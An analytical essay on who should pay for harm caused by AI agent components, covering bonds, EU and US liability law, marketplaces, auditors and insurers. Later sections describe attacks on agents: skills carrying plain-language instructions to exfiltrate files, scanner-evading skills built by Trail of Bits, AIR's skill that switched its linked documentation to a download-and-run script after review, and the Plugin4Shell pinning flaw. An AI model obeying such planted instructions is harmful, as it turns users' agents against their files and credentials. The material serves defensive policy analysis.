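A student who releases a free skill is unlikely to have $200,000. The marketplace could instead ask for a bond that grows with the number of installations. In the main example, with $50 of theft per installation and a 50% chance of proof, the bond is $100 per installation, so a skill with 20 users needs $2,000. At 5%, that costs its author $100 a year. If the skill could reach only $5 worth of data per user, the bond would fall to $200. However, a rival could make an honest author's bond unaffordable by inflating the install count, so the marketplace would have to count users more carefully than most do now.

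*AgentCity* (2026), a design for an economy of autonomous agents, has the same difficulty. It calls for a stake of about 3.76 times the value of a high-risk task, or $37,600 for a $10,000 job. At 5% annual interest, locking up that sum for 30 days costs only about $155, but small operators may not have the money. If a component stayed installed for years, they would have to keep the money locked up for that long.

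*AgentCity* lets several agents pool their stakes, which spreads the cost but can weaken the deterrent. Suppose ten publishers each put $20,000 into a shared $200,000 bond, and one of them steals $100,000 with a 50% chance of getting caught. That publisher expects to lose $10,000, while the other nine expect to lose $90,000 between them. The full bond is still available to compensate the victims, but the publisher profits from the theft on average.

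*AgentCity* addresses this by making the offender bear most of the loss. In the example, that works only if the pool can collect more than the $20,000 the offender put in. To do so, it must know who the offender is and be able to make them pay. Members have a reason to watch one another, since each could lose $20,000. But they may not know how to inspect each other's code, and *AgentCity* warns that a careless pool manager could admit unqualified members.

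A sponsor could also post the whole bond. An employer with $200,000 at stake would have good reason to check a developer's work, and could dismiss a developer who stole. If the job is worth $200,000 more to the developer than the next best one, the developer has as much to lose as if they had posted the bond themselves. A charity that sponsors hundreds of strangers has no comparable way to punish theft, and neither does an insurer that can't recover its money from the publisher.

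## Liability: making publishers pay for harm

Liability requires no deposit, so a student can publish a skill without locking up $200,000 and owes money only if the skill harms someone and a court awards damages. In the deterrence rule, D is the amount victims actually collect. Liability also suits carelessness better than a bond set by the publisher's gain, because courts look at the victim's loss. A publisher who skips a week of testing may save a few hundred dollars, but a missed flaw could cost a hospital $1 million.

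### Strict liability and negligence

Under strict liability, publishers pay for the harm their components cause, however careful they were. Under negligence, they pay only if they took less care than a reasonable publisher would have. Either rule can lead a publisher to take the right amount of care.

Suppose a component could cause $1 million of harm in a year, and its publisher can choose between no testing, basic tests and an outside security review. The last two columns show the cost of each precaution plus the average damages, for a publisher who can pay in full and for one who owns only $20,000.

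| Precaution | Cost per year | Chance of harm | Total cost, able to pay $1 million | Total cost, able to pay $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No testing | $0 | 4% | $40,000 | $800 |
| Basic tests | $500 | 1% | $10,500 | $700 |
| Outside review | $5,000 | 0.2% | $7,000 | $5,040 |

Under strict liability, a publisher who can pay in full chooses the review because its total of $7,000 is the lowest. Under negligence, a court that weighed the same figures would expect a reasonable publisher to pay for the review. The publisher would again choose it, spending $5,000 and owing nothing after an accident, because stopping at basic tests would cost $10,500 on average.

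Even with the review, harm averages $2,000 a year. The publisher bears it under strict liability and the victims bear it under negligence, so the choice of rule affects which components stay on the market. A component that brings in $6,000 a year earns less than its full cost of $7,000, which includes that harm. Its publisher would withdraw it under strict liability, but would keep selling it under negligence and make $1,000 a year.

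Negligence also requires courts to decide how much testing is reasonable, which is hard for products as new as agent skills. Strict liability avoids that question but gives users less reason to be careful, so laws often reduce compensation when the victim was also at fault.

### Publishers who cannot pay

Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) analyses people who cannot pay for all the harm they might cause. A publisher with $20,000 who could cause $1 million of harm takes only as much care as if the harm were $20,000, because it cannot lose more than that. In the table, such a publisher chooses basic tests, for an average cost to itself of $700. The average cost to publisher and victims together rises from $7,000 to $10,500.

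Negligence works slightly better than strict liability. With these figures, strict liability leads publishers to pay for the review only if they own more than $562,500. Under negligence, $450,000 is enough, because a publisher who pays for the review owes no damages. Neither rule would lead a publisher with $20,000 to pay for the review.

Publishers can also reduce how much they stand to lose. A publisher that works through a limited company with $1,000 in its account usually risks only that $1,000, and its cheapest choice is then to skip testing. The effect is the same if a publisher has $20,000 but victims collect only one time in twenty.

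Shavell also finds that people who couldn't pay for the harm they might cause have little reason to buy insurance. For a publisher that runs basic tests and has $20,000 in assets, $1 million of cover would cost about $10,000 a year but save only $200 a year in expected damages.

Thieves can be harder to collect from than careless publishers, because they expect a lawsuit and can move the money beforehand. The publisher of the bookkeeping skill had a D of $10,000. If it could empty the account before victims noticed, D would be zero, and deterring the theft would take a larger bond or a more valuable business.

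### One claim, from victim to publisher

Suppose a freelance translator in Hamburg installs a free skill advertised as a way to tidy her folders. It wipes her files, ruins her laptop and copies her bank password, which a thief uses to empty her account. She has lost €13,700 and wants the publisher to pay.

To hold a publisher liable, the victim first has to find them, and she knows only an account name. The marketplace may have an email address and some connection records, and a court may be able to order it to hand them over. If the publisher registered with a throwaway email address through an anonymising service, those records won't identify them. A verified name isn't always reliable. Fox Tempest, which signed malware for other criminals, very likely used stolen identities, so tracing one of its certificates would probably have led to someone whose identity had been stolen.

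Then she needs a court with power over the publisher. Within the EU, she can usually sue where the damage occurred, and other member states will enforce the judgment. If the publisher is based elsewhere, she may win in Hamburg and then have to ask a foreign court to recognise the judgment, and some will refuse. An American victim of a foreign publisher faces an earlier obstacle, since US courts generally require evidence that the publisher aimed its activity at the place where the victim is suing. A web page that anyone can open is often not enough.

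The publisher may also point to the licence. The MIT licence, a very common open-source licence, provides software "as is", without any warranty, and disclaims liability for any damages. Under German law, standard terms cannot exclude liability for intentional harm or gross negligence, so the licence would not protect a publisher who steals, but it could help one who was only slightly careless. It does not bind people who never accepted it, such as a colleague who received a malicious link from the translator's account. Publishers of paid services may add terms that send disputes to a court or arbitrator in their own country.

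Finally, she has to prove that the skill caused the loss. The publisher may answer that the model misread an instruction to remove old files, that the agent's maker let the command run without asking, or that she clicked "approve". These defenses are sometimes valid. When Li and colleagues attacked a live agent through flawed skills, the planted command usually ran in the agent's command shell before the skill had started. To settle the matter, she needs the exact version of the skill and a log of the agent's actions. But the publisher of postmark-mcp deleted the package when researchers asked about it, and the publisher of a remote server holds its code and logs from the start.

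In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) calls this last difficulty the "many hands problem". Companies that design an agent, companies that offer it to the public and people who use it may each bear some responsibility, and each can blame the others.

Suppose, for illustration, that the four steps have chances of success of 100%, 90%, 80% and 50% against a company with an office in Hamburg. The claim then succeeds 36% of the time and is worth about €4,900 on average. Against an anonymous publisher abroad, with chances of 20%, 30%, 80% and 50%, it succeeds 2.4% of the time and is worth about €330. If the case costs €3,000 to bring, the translator will sue only the company, so the anonymous publisher's chance of paying falls to zero.

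If 2,000 users had lost similar sums, they could share the cost of a lawsuit. That would make it worth suing a publisher they could find, but would do little to help them find one who was hiding.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not careless, and it counts software as a product, including AI systems and software that runs in the cloud. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a security flaw can make it defective.

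The new rules help with two of the translator's steps. Publishers cannot use contract terms to limit what they owe under the Directive, so the MIT licence's disclaimer would not help. Claimants still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the publisher to disclose evidence. If the publisher refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The European Union's example is a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system.

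An anonymous publisher can ignore the order. The court would then presume a defect, but the translator would have a judgment against an account name, with no identified person to collect from.

For products from outside the EU, claimants can turn to the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative, but a user who downloads a skill directly from a foreign publisher may find that neither exists. If no responsible business in the EU can be identified, a distributor becomes liable unless it names one, or names its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request. The same rule applies to an online marketplace only if consumers can buy from traders there and its presentation would lead an average consumer to think that it supplies the product itself or controls the seller. A marketplace that clearly shows each publisher's name will probably avoid liability under this rule, but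 the risk is greater if it puts its own brand on other people's components.

The agent's maker is liable for a component if it supplied the component or consented to its integration. Merely making integration possible, or recommending certain brands, does not count as consent. The Directive gives the example of a smart television advertised as including a video app that the buyer has to download from another company. The television maker is liable for defects in the app, alongside the app's maker. Similarly, a company that advertises an agent with a particular plugin would probably be liable for that plugin, but not for everything users could install. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an agent under its own brand also counts as a manufacturer.

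Many losses typical of agent components fall outside the Directive. If the publisher supplied the skill in the course of business, the translator's claim would look like this:

| Loss | Amount | Can she claim it under the Directive? |
|---|---|---|
| Recovering family photos | €1,500 | Yes, if she had no free backup |
| Replacing a laptop used for work and at home | €1,200 | Yes |
| Redoing translations for clients | €3,000 | No, because the files were for work |
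| Money taken from her bank account | €8,000 | No, because it is a purely financial loss |

She could claim €2,700, about a fifth of her loss. A company could claim nothing, because the Directive compensates only individuals. The Directive also doesn't cover breaches of privacy, although EU data protection law gives people a separate right to compensation. Victims can still sue for other losses under national law, but they can't rely on the Directive. According to ActuIA, the bank JPMorgan Chase warned on 13 October 2026 that customers who give an agent their login details would have to bear the resulting losses.

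The Directive will therefore do more about careless publishers whose components destroy files than about thieves who steal passwords and money.

It is also unclear whether courts will treat a skill made only of text as a product. The Directive covers software but excludes information, such as the content of e-books. Li and colleagues report that more than half of the skills on ClawHub contain no executable code. A publisher could argue that such a skill is a document, and a victim could reply that an agent follows it like a program.

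### Free software and national laws

The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Uploading such software to an open repository doesn't by itself count as commercial. Charging for it does, and so does requiring personal data for purposes other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

Free products are not always exempt, because companies also give products away for business reasons. In *Neue Produkthaftung*, Januschewsky (2026) tentatively concludes that the exclusion would not cover a free tool that a business offers on its own website. The tool server that a database company gives away to attract subscribers is a similar case. The translator could sue that company under the Directive, but not a hobbyist who wrote the same code.

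Member states have to write the Directive into their own laws, and not all of them are ready. According to Januschewsky, the German parliament passed its law on 8 October 2026, and it was in the official gazette by 27 October. In Austria, consultation on the ministry's draft ended on 12 November, but the government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December.

The delay matters because private parties generally cannot sue each other under a directive until national law implements it. An Austrian user harmed before then would have to rely on the old law, under which it was disputed whether software was a product. Components already on the market also stay under the old rules, although an update that substantially changes a component can make it count as a new product.

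### Reporting duties and the withdrawn AI rules

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which applies directly in every member state, sets security requirements for software and connected devices. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, and most of its other requirements follow in December 2027. Manufacturers now have to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and to report severe security incidents. Early reports can help victims find out what happened, though the reporting duties don't compensate them. Once the main requirements apply, courts will presume a product defective under the Product Liability Directive if the victim shows that it breached a relevant requirement.

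Before the reporting duties began, the European Commission published 80 pages of guidance on which open-source projects count as commercial. According to Open Source For You's *EU Clarifies CRA Rules For Non Commercial Open Source*, these include projects that sell software, offer paid enterprise editions or make money from services provided through the software. Freely available software with no such business behind it is generally exempt.

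The Act has a separate category for open-source stewards, which are organisations other than manufacturers that give sustained support to free software intended for commercial use, such as a foundation that maintains a popular library. Some of the reporting duties apply to stewards, as Springlex's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards* shows. Stewards must also have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities, but they do not face the Act's fines. A steward has to be a legal entity, so a foundation that maintained a widely used tool server could be one, but an individual volunteer could not.

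inno3's *Open source and AI* points out that the exemptions in the Product Liability Directive, the Cyber Resilience Act and the EU's AI Act don't match, so one law may exempt a developer whom another covers. Volunteers who want to know where they stand have to check all three.

The Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI systems to prove fault and causation, including for losses that the Product Liability Directive leaves out. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members called for its return in a European Parliament debate on 22 October 2026. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook.

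Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, says in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) that several members of the parliament see gaps in the law after recent incidents involving AI agents. The debate is mostly about companies that build AI models. A revived directive might help the translator in a dispute with the agent's maker, but it would help less against the publisher of an ordinary script, because the script is not an AI system.

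### The law in the United States

Victims in the United States rely mainly on contract law and tort law, which covers wrongs other than breach of contract. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Commercial Code's rules on the sale of goods, and courts often apply them to software. Under these rules, a professional seller implicitly promises that goods are fit for their ordinary purpose, but a conspicuous "as is" notice usually cancels that promise. If a component is free, there may be no sale and therefore no implicit promise.

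In tort, a victim may claim that the publisher was negligent or that the component was a defective product. Courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed over the design of Character.AI, a chatbot app. Even if a court treats software as a product, the economic loss rule generally bars tort claims for purely financial harm. The money taken from the translator's bank account could therefore be as hard to recover from a careless publisher in the United States as under the EU's Directive.

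The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims sue people who break into their computers, usually if the loss is at least $5,000, but it expressly rules out suits for negligent software design. A user could sue the owner of postmark-mcp under this law if that person could be found, but not the author of a travel skill that failed to check the name of a city.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act gives marketplaces strong protection, since it largely shields websites from liability for what other people publish on them. In *Diep v. Apple* (2024), a federal appeals court relied largely on section 230 when it upheld the dismissal of a suit by people who lost cryptocurrency through a fake wallet app in Apple's App Store. A marketplace for skills would probably rely on the same defence.

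Some states have limited what defendants can blame on AI. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation or argue that somebody else was at fault. Since 2024, Utah has barred companies from defending themselves against consumer protection claims by saying that generative AI committed the violation. Under both laws, victims must still prove which of several parties caused the loss.

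Congress is considering broader rules. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would give AI firms a duty of care and override state AI laws. More proposals followed in autumn. A bipartisan group of senators called for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models that people misuse, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue its developers.

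The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable to third parties for their models' unintended actions. It was still a discussion draft in early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), and would not override stronger state laws. If it became law and a model's unintended actions harmed patients whose records were on a clinic's laptop, they might be able to sue the company that built the model. The draft targets model developers, so it would do little about someone who published a malicious skill.

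### Who should pay when an agent does the damage

Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, uses agency law, the rules for people who act on behalf of others, as a guide to who should be liable, in what circumstances and to what standard. Kolt doesn't propose applying these rules directly to AI agents.

Under US agency law, an employer or other principal is liable for wrongs that an agent commits within its authority, and for harm caused by the principal's own negligence in choosing, training or supervising the agent. Kolt suggests a comparable rule for companies that design, deploy and supervise AI agents. That rule could be extended to components, covering, for example, a clinic that let an agent on a computer holding patient records install a skill from a week-old account.

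Other scholars warn against relying on agency law. A principal's liability depends on how much control it has over the agent, so a company could reduce its liability by supervising its AI less. Simon Chesterman, whom Kolt cites, calls the agency relationship "actively unhelpful" for autonomous systems because it presumes that the AI itself bears some responsibility. Critics have long worried that people will use computers as scapegoats. A few scholars would hold AI agents directly accountable under some conditions, but an agent with no money of its own couldn't pay a judgment, so somebody else would still have to.

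Kolt shares the concern about control and prefers to ask who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. For flawed skills, the answer to both questions is often the agent's maker, which controls how the agent launches commands and usually has more money than a hobbyist who publishes a skill. For a malicious skill, the answers can differ. The thief could have prevented the harm by not stealing but cannot be made to pay, while the agent's maker could pay but may have had no chance to inspect the skill. Kolt gives no formula for weighing the two factors.

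Agency law also limits liability to foreseeable harm. Kolt doubts that this suits AI agents, whose behaviour is hard to predict. But removing the limit may not make companies more careful, because a company cannot easily guard against harm it cannot foresee. It might raise its prices to cover the damages instead.

Agency law expects more from agents with special skills, which suggests a higher standard of care for an AI agent built for medicine than for a general one used by a doctor. Kolt warns that large AI companies might then avoid building specialised agents and leave them to smaller firms with fewer resources for safety. The same could happen with components, with wealthy companies offering general tools and leaving those for medicine and tax to publishers less able to pay damages.

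Tomašev and colleagues recommend stricter "liability firebreaks" for actions that nobody can undo, such as a financial trade or the deletion of a database. A firebreak is meant to settle who is responsible for the action before the agent passes the work further down a chain of agents and tools. The translator's case would have been easier if her agent's maker had accepted responsibility for deletions or required her approval for each one.

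### Volunteers and the companies that use their work

Full liability would be a bad deal for many people who write free components, and many of them would sensibly stop publishing. Suppose a volunteer's component has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 million of harm. A volunteer who owns a $300,000 house would risk losing it, an expected loss of $300 a year, while earning nothing from the component. Defending against even a mistaken claim could cost thousands of dollars.

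Liability could drive out the volunteers whom victims could have found and sued. Publishers who have no assets, or whom nobody can trace, would lose nothing under the new rule and have no reason to leave, so the ones who stayed would not be the safest.

Similar fears shaped the Cyber Resilience Act. ITPro's *Reprieve for open source industry as agreement reached on Cyber Resilience Act* describes late changes that relaxed the rules for open-source developers after concern about harm to European software. The argument against liability is weaker for theft, because an honest volunteer has only false accusations to fear. The Product Liability Directive's exclusion still leaves volunteers liable under other national laws, so a thief cannot escape all liability by publishing for free.

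The usual reply is to place liability on the businesses that profit from free components. Under the Directive, a manufacturer that builds a volunteer's software into its product is liable for defects in that software, and the volunteer is not. A company with 10,000 customers could cover an average loss of $1,000 a year by charging each customer 10 cents more a year. It can also test the component, pay the volunteer to fix it, or choose another one. According to BCLP's *The Cyber Resilience Act's obligations for open source software*, manufacturers that find a flaw in a free component should tell its maintainer and share details of any fix they make. Negligent manufacturers face fines of up to €15 million or, for larger companies, a percentage of turnover.

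Suppose a company had sold home servers containing the backdoored version of XZ Utils, and attackers had used the backdoor to wipe customers' family photos. Under the Directive, the company could not reduce its liability by blaming the attackers, and the volunteer who had maintained XZ Utils for years would owe nothing. The company could still escape liability if it proved that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That would be hard to prove, since a developer at Microsoft found the backdoor after noticing slow logins.

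A manufacturer may agree not to seek repayment from a small firm whose software caused the damage. This helps small firms find customers, but it removes much of their reason to be careful if the manufacturer does not check their work.

Shifting liability to integrators also has drawbacks. Companies may use only components from well-known publishers, which makes it harder for new publishers to get started. They may also leave the testing to one another. If 50 companies use the same free component, they could split a $5,000 review for $100 each, but each would rather let the others pay.

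The reply also fails when there is no integrator. A user who finds a hobbyist's free skill on an open marketplace and installs it personally has nobody to sue under the Directive. The hobbyist is exempt, the agent's maker only made the installation possible, and the marketplace doesn't present the skill as its own. Many agent components reach users this way. To close the gap, lawmakers would have to make the agent's maker or the marketplace responsible for components that strangers publish, or require one of them to carry insurance.

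## Marketplaces, auditors and insurers as guarantors

Responsibility for an unknown publisher's component could fall on a larger party that victims can find, that has money, and that can exclude that publisher. Marketplaces, auditors and insurers are the obvious candidates.

### Gatekeepers

In *Gatekeepers* (1986), the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman set out the theory that a gatekeeper can prevent misconduct by withholding something the wrongdoer needs. An accountant can refuse to sign false accounts, and a pharmacist can refuse to fill a forged prescription.

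Kraakman would hold gatekeepers liable only where ordinary penalties fail, as they do against anonymous or judgment-proof publishers, and where gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to step in. He also requires that the law can get gatekeepers to detect misconduct at a reasonable cost, and that wrongdoers can't switch to a laxer gatekeeper.

That last condition is hard to meet for agent components. A publisher banned from ClawHub can offer the same skill on skills.sh or persuade people to add a private marketplace to Claude Code. The agent's maker is harder to bypass, because every component has to run through its program.

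Whether a marketplace gains by checking a component depends on a simple comparison:

cost of the check < m × d × L

Here m is the chance that a submitted component is malicious, d is the chance that the check catches it, and L is what the marketplace loses when it lets a malicious component through.

Suppose 0.3% of the skills submitted to a marketplace are malicious, and a $500 review catches half of them. Each malicious skill that gets through reaches 2,000 users and costs each of them $300, a total of $600,000. If the marketplace must pay for that harm, a review saves it 0.003 × 0.5 × $600,000 = $900 on average, which is more than the review costs. If the marketplace would lose only $50,000 of business, a review saves it $75 on average, so it will run a cheap automated scan instead. A guarantor therefore has a financial reason to check only if it can detect misconduct and loses something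 when it fails to.

A large L also gives the marketplace a reason to turn away small publishers. Half of the malicious skills still get past the review, so each listing costs the marketplace another $900 in expected damages. With the $500 review, it would reject any publisher who brings in less than $1,400, which includes nearly everyone who writes free components. A cap on users would reduce this problem. A skill limited to 20 users can cause at most $6,000 of harm, or $18 on average without any review, so the marketplace could admit newcomers without review and review them when they outgrow the cap.

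### What marketplaces check and promise

ClawHub's rules have changed quickly. In early 2026, according to Snyk, nobody reviewed a skill's code before it was listed. Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* reported that at least eight skills it had confirmed as malicious were still available on ClawHub at publication.

*ClawHub Security Signals*, by Koc, Erichsen and colleagues, describes how ClawHub scanned skills as of May 2026. Three scanners examined each skill. An AI model then weighed their results along with information about the skill's origin, and labeled the skill clean, suspicious or malicious. Signing the approved version was still only a proposal.

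| Marketplace | Who can publish | Review | What the user sees | What it does not promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub | Anyone with a week-old GitHub account | Three scanners and an AI verdict | The verdict and its reasons | To maintain or patch skills |
| skills.sh | Anyone with a public code repository | Scanners from Gen, Socket and Snyk | A separate result from each scanner | That listed skills are safe or of good quality |
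| Anthropic's official marketplace | Publishers Anthropic selects | Anthropic's own selection | Inclusion in the marketplace | That plugins work as intended |
| Anthropic's community marketplace | Outside publishers | Automated screening, then a fixed version | Inclusion in the marketplace | That plugins work as intended |
| Official MCP Registry | Anyone who can prove control of a name | Little or none | A verified name | That anyone has checked the server for malware |

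Only a few of these checks concern the publisher. Microsoft's marketplace for VS Code extensions goes a little further by giving a verified badge to publishers who prove control of a web domain and have had an extension listed for at least six months. These requirements work like Friedman and Resnick's dues, but the group behind Clean Master behaved well for about six years before its attack.

A badge can also cover less than it appears to. The skills.sh page for one skill, *virustotal-automation* (2026), shows a pass from Socket that dates from 16 February 2026 and applies to one version of the code. Users who install a later version may be reassured by a check that didn't cover it.

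Marketplaces mostly remove listings in response to complaints, as they did with the cloned Paperclip skills. According to TechRadar, taking those listings down left copies on users' machines, which people had to remove by hand.

So far L is small for most of these marketplaces, because the law rarely holds them liable for what third parties publish, listings are mostly free, and users whose passwords are stolen seldom know which skill stole them.

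### How much the scanners catch

Koc and colleagues compared the results of ClawHub's three scanners on 67,453 skills. VirusTotal, which Google owns, checks files with about seventy antivirus engines. The second scanner looks for dangerous patterns in code and text, and the third, NVIDIA's SkillSpector, looks for risky instructions and excessive access.

All three scanners flagged the same skill in only 0.69% of cases, and 81.9% of the flagged skills had a flag from just one scanner. Some disagreement is healthy because the scanners look for different things. VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 skills ClawHub labelled malicious, while SkillSpector flagged only 14 of them. But SkillSpector flagged three quarters of the 25,504 skills ClawHub labelled suspicious.

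These labels are ClawHub's automated verdicts, which no human had checked. Koc and colleagues work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, so they were studying their employers' tools, although the results are hardly favorable.

The label "malicious" seems to depend largely on recognisable malware, but many malicious skills contain none. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) covers 35,878 skills submitted to the service. VirusTotal classed 6,637 of them (18.5%) as malicious, and 62% of those contained no malicious code. Instead, they contained instructions in ordinary language for the agent to do something harmful, such as sending files to a stranger.

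The 18.5% is far above ClawHub's 0.3%. People probably submit skills that already worry them, so VirusTotal's sample is weak evidence of how common malicious skills are on any marketplace. The gap may also reflect a broader definition of malice. VirusTotal has a commercial interest here too, since the post recommends its own scanning.

Encouragingly, only 90 of the malicious skills, or 1.4%, hid the harmful instruction from a person reading the file in the usual way, though VirusTotal treats that figure as a minimum. Most of the other harmful instructions looked routine but were visible. If a reviewer paid $50 an hour spent ten minutes on each of ClawHub's 25,504 suspicious skills, the work would take about 4,250 hours and cost about $213,000, which a large company could afford. The company would have to pay again to review updates, and the reviewer would miss any malicious skill that the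 scanners had labelled clean.

Determined attackers can get malicious skills past security scanners. Researchers at the security consultancy Trail of Bits wrote four malicious skills and tested them against the scanners at ClawHub and skills.sh and one made by Cisco (*The sorry state of skill distribution*, 2026). Each scanner failed to flag at least one of them. Three of the skills took less than an hour in total to devise and build, and the fourth took a few hours because the researchers had to try several wordings.

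The main weakness of scanning is that attackers can keep trying. If a scanner catches 90% of attempts and the attacker can run the same scanner privately, the attacker needs about ten tries on average. In the marketplace's calculation, d may then be high for a careless thief but close to zero for one who tests privately first. Trail of Bits submitted improvements to Cisco's scanner but concluded that organisations should use collections curated by people, one of which it maintains.

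Stricter scanning brings false alarms. *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) describes how a small company ran the scanner SkillSpector, without its optional AI mode, on 107 sets of skills, plugins and settings. Of the 276 serious alerts, 269 were false and seven pointed to real weaknesses. None of the flagged items was malicious. The scanner also blocked nine of the ten bad skills that the company had planted as a test, but those skills were not written to evade it.

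Trail of Bits found a harder case in Anthropic's skills for office documents. One script does something that would look alarming in a skill from an unknown developer, apparently for a good technical reason. Cisco's scanner accepted the explanation in the file, much as it accepted a false one in one of the malicious skills.

### A skill that changed after review

In June 2026, the security firm AIR published an experiment in which its skill sent agents to an outside web page. The Hacker News (2026) and Hoppe describe how it worked.

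AIR wrote a competent-looking skill that helped non-technical users build a web page with Stitch, a Google design tool. The skill instructed the agent to follow the setup instructions on a documentation site that AIR owned. The site had a plausible name and at first led to Google's genuine documentation.

AIR then offered the skill to a popular collection of 156 skills, whose maintainers accepted it after a few days. The collection had about 36,000 GitHub stars, which made the skill look established. Scanners from Cisco, NVIDIA and skills.sh all passed it. AIR advertised the skill on Instagram to marketers and designers. Once enough people had installed it, AIR replaced the documentation with instructions to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR, but a malicious script could have done anything the agent was able to do.

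AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, including some on corporate accounts. Nobody else has confirmed that number, and AIR was about to launch a marketplace, so it gained from making existing ones look unsafe. The method has better support, since Hoppe found the submission, the review and the skill file on GitHub, and The Hacker News notes that Trail of Bits had bypassed several of the same scanners three weeks earlier.

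A human reviewer would also have had trouble spotting the fault. According to Hoppe, the instructions resembled what a careful author would write for a new tool, and only someone who knew Google's real address would have noticed the problem. The file was still in the collection on 23 September, three months after AIR explained what it was, so the people who accepted it evidently had little to lose by leaving it there.

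A marketplace could refuse skills that take instructions from outside pages, or copy those pages and review them with the skill. That would rule out many honest skills whose documentation changes often.

### When the pinned version is not the one that runs

Pinning is a standard marketplace defence against changes made to a component after review. The marketplace records a fingerprint of the version it reviewed, and the agent is supposed to install only that version. Anthropic's community marketplace relies on pinning.

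On 17 September 2026, AIR disclosed a flaw in the coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. According to *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026), the agents requested the pinned version of a plugin but did not check that they had received it. Someone who controlled the plugin's code repository could make an agent install different code but report the approved version. The victim did not have to click on anything.

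The fix is a short check after the download. Anthropic and OpenAI had added it by 21 September. Microsoft had not, and Google did not plan to because it was retiring the Gemini CLI.

AIR's *Plugin4Shell* argues that marketplaces could not have fixed the flaw because the faulty step happened inside the agent. It says that customers of AIR's own marketplace and filter were safe, so the report also advertises AIR's products. The vendors' fixes are better evidence of the flaw than AIR's account of its importance.

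Finding a guarantor is complicated because a marketplace might review a plugin carefully and record the right version, yet users could still receive malicious code because the agent's maker made a mistake. If the law held only the marketplace liable, it would pay for a fault it could not fix. A contract between the marketplace and the agent's maker could set out who pays for which failure, and would give the maker a reason to test the step that the marketplace depends on.

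### Auditors and the people who pay them

A marketplace can leave the checking to an auditor, but the auditor needs a reason to do it properly. If publishers choose and pay their auditors, a strict auditor loses customers. Suppose three auditors each independently reject a bad component 80% of the time. A publisher who can try all three and needs only one approval gets it with a probability of 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%.

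Benjamin Edelman studied a similar arrangement in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009). Websites paid the company TRUSTe to certify their privacy practices. Certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified ones, probably because dubious sites had the most to gain from certification.

Changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked can make their reports more accurate. In Gujarat, India, factories traditionally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues describe an experiment that randomly assigned auditors to some factories. A central fund paid these auditors, other inspectors repeated some of their measurements, and in the second year accurate auditors earned more. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a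 factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution.

A marketplace could do the same by collecting a fee from publishers, assigning the auditors itself and repeating some of the reviews. Suppose an auditor is paid $5,000 and can save $4,500 by running a free scanner instead of reading the code. If the marketplace repeats 5% of reviews and always notices the shortcut, then under the deterrence rule the auditor must have more than $90,000 to lose. If it repeats 20%, the threshold falls to $22,500. An established firm could easily have that much at stake in future contracts, but a new one might have to post a bond.

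Scanner companies currently risk much less. Security software terms usually exclude liability for missed malware, and people who see a badge on a marketplace have no contract with the scanner's maker. On 26 November 2026, AIR found a skill on skills.sh that installed a Windows trojan. ThreatRoundup reports that all three of the site's audits had passed it. When every scanner misses the same malware, customers have little reason to switch between them.

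False alarms are more visible than missed threats. A publisher whose harmless skill gets a warning will complain the same day, while a user whose password has been copied may never find out. A scanner company that hears mostly from annoyed publishers will be tempted to make its scanner more lenient.

### Insurance that rewards care

An insurer has a more direct reason to judge risk well, because it loses money when it is wrong. It can also solve the judgment-proof problem. In the liability example, a publisher with only $20,000 chose basic tests over a $5,000 outside review. Before overheads, an insurer would charge that publisher about $10,000 a year for full cover with basic tests and $2,000 with the review. The review would then save $8,000 in premiums, so the publisher would pay for it.

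Publishers like this have no reason to buy this insurance voluntarily, as Shavell showed, so a marketplace or a law would have to require it. The review and the premium together cost $7,000 a year, so a hobbyist would stop publishing unless a sponsor paid or the marketplace insured all its small publishers under one policy.

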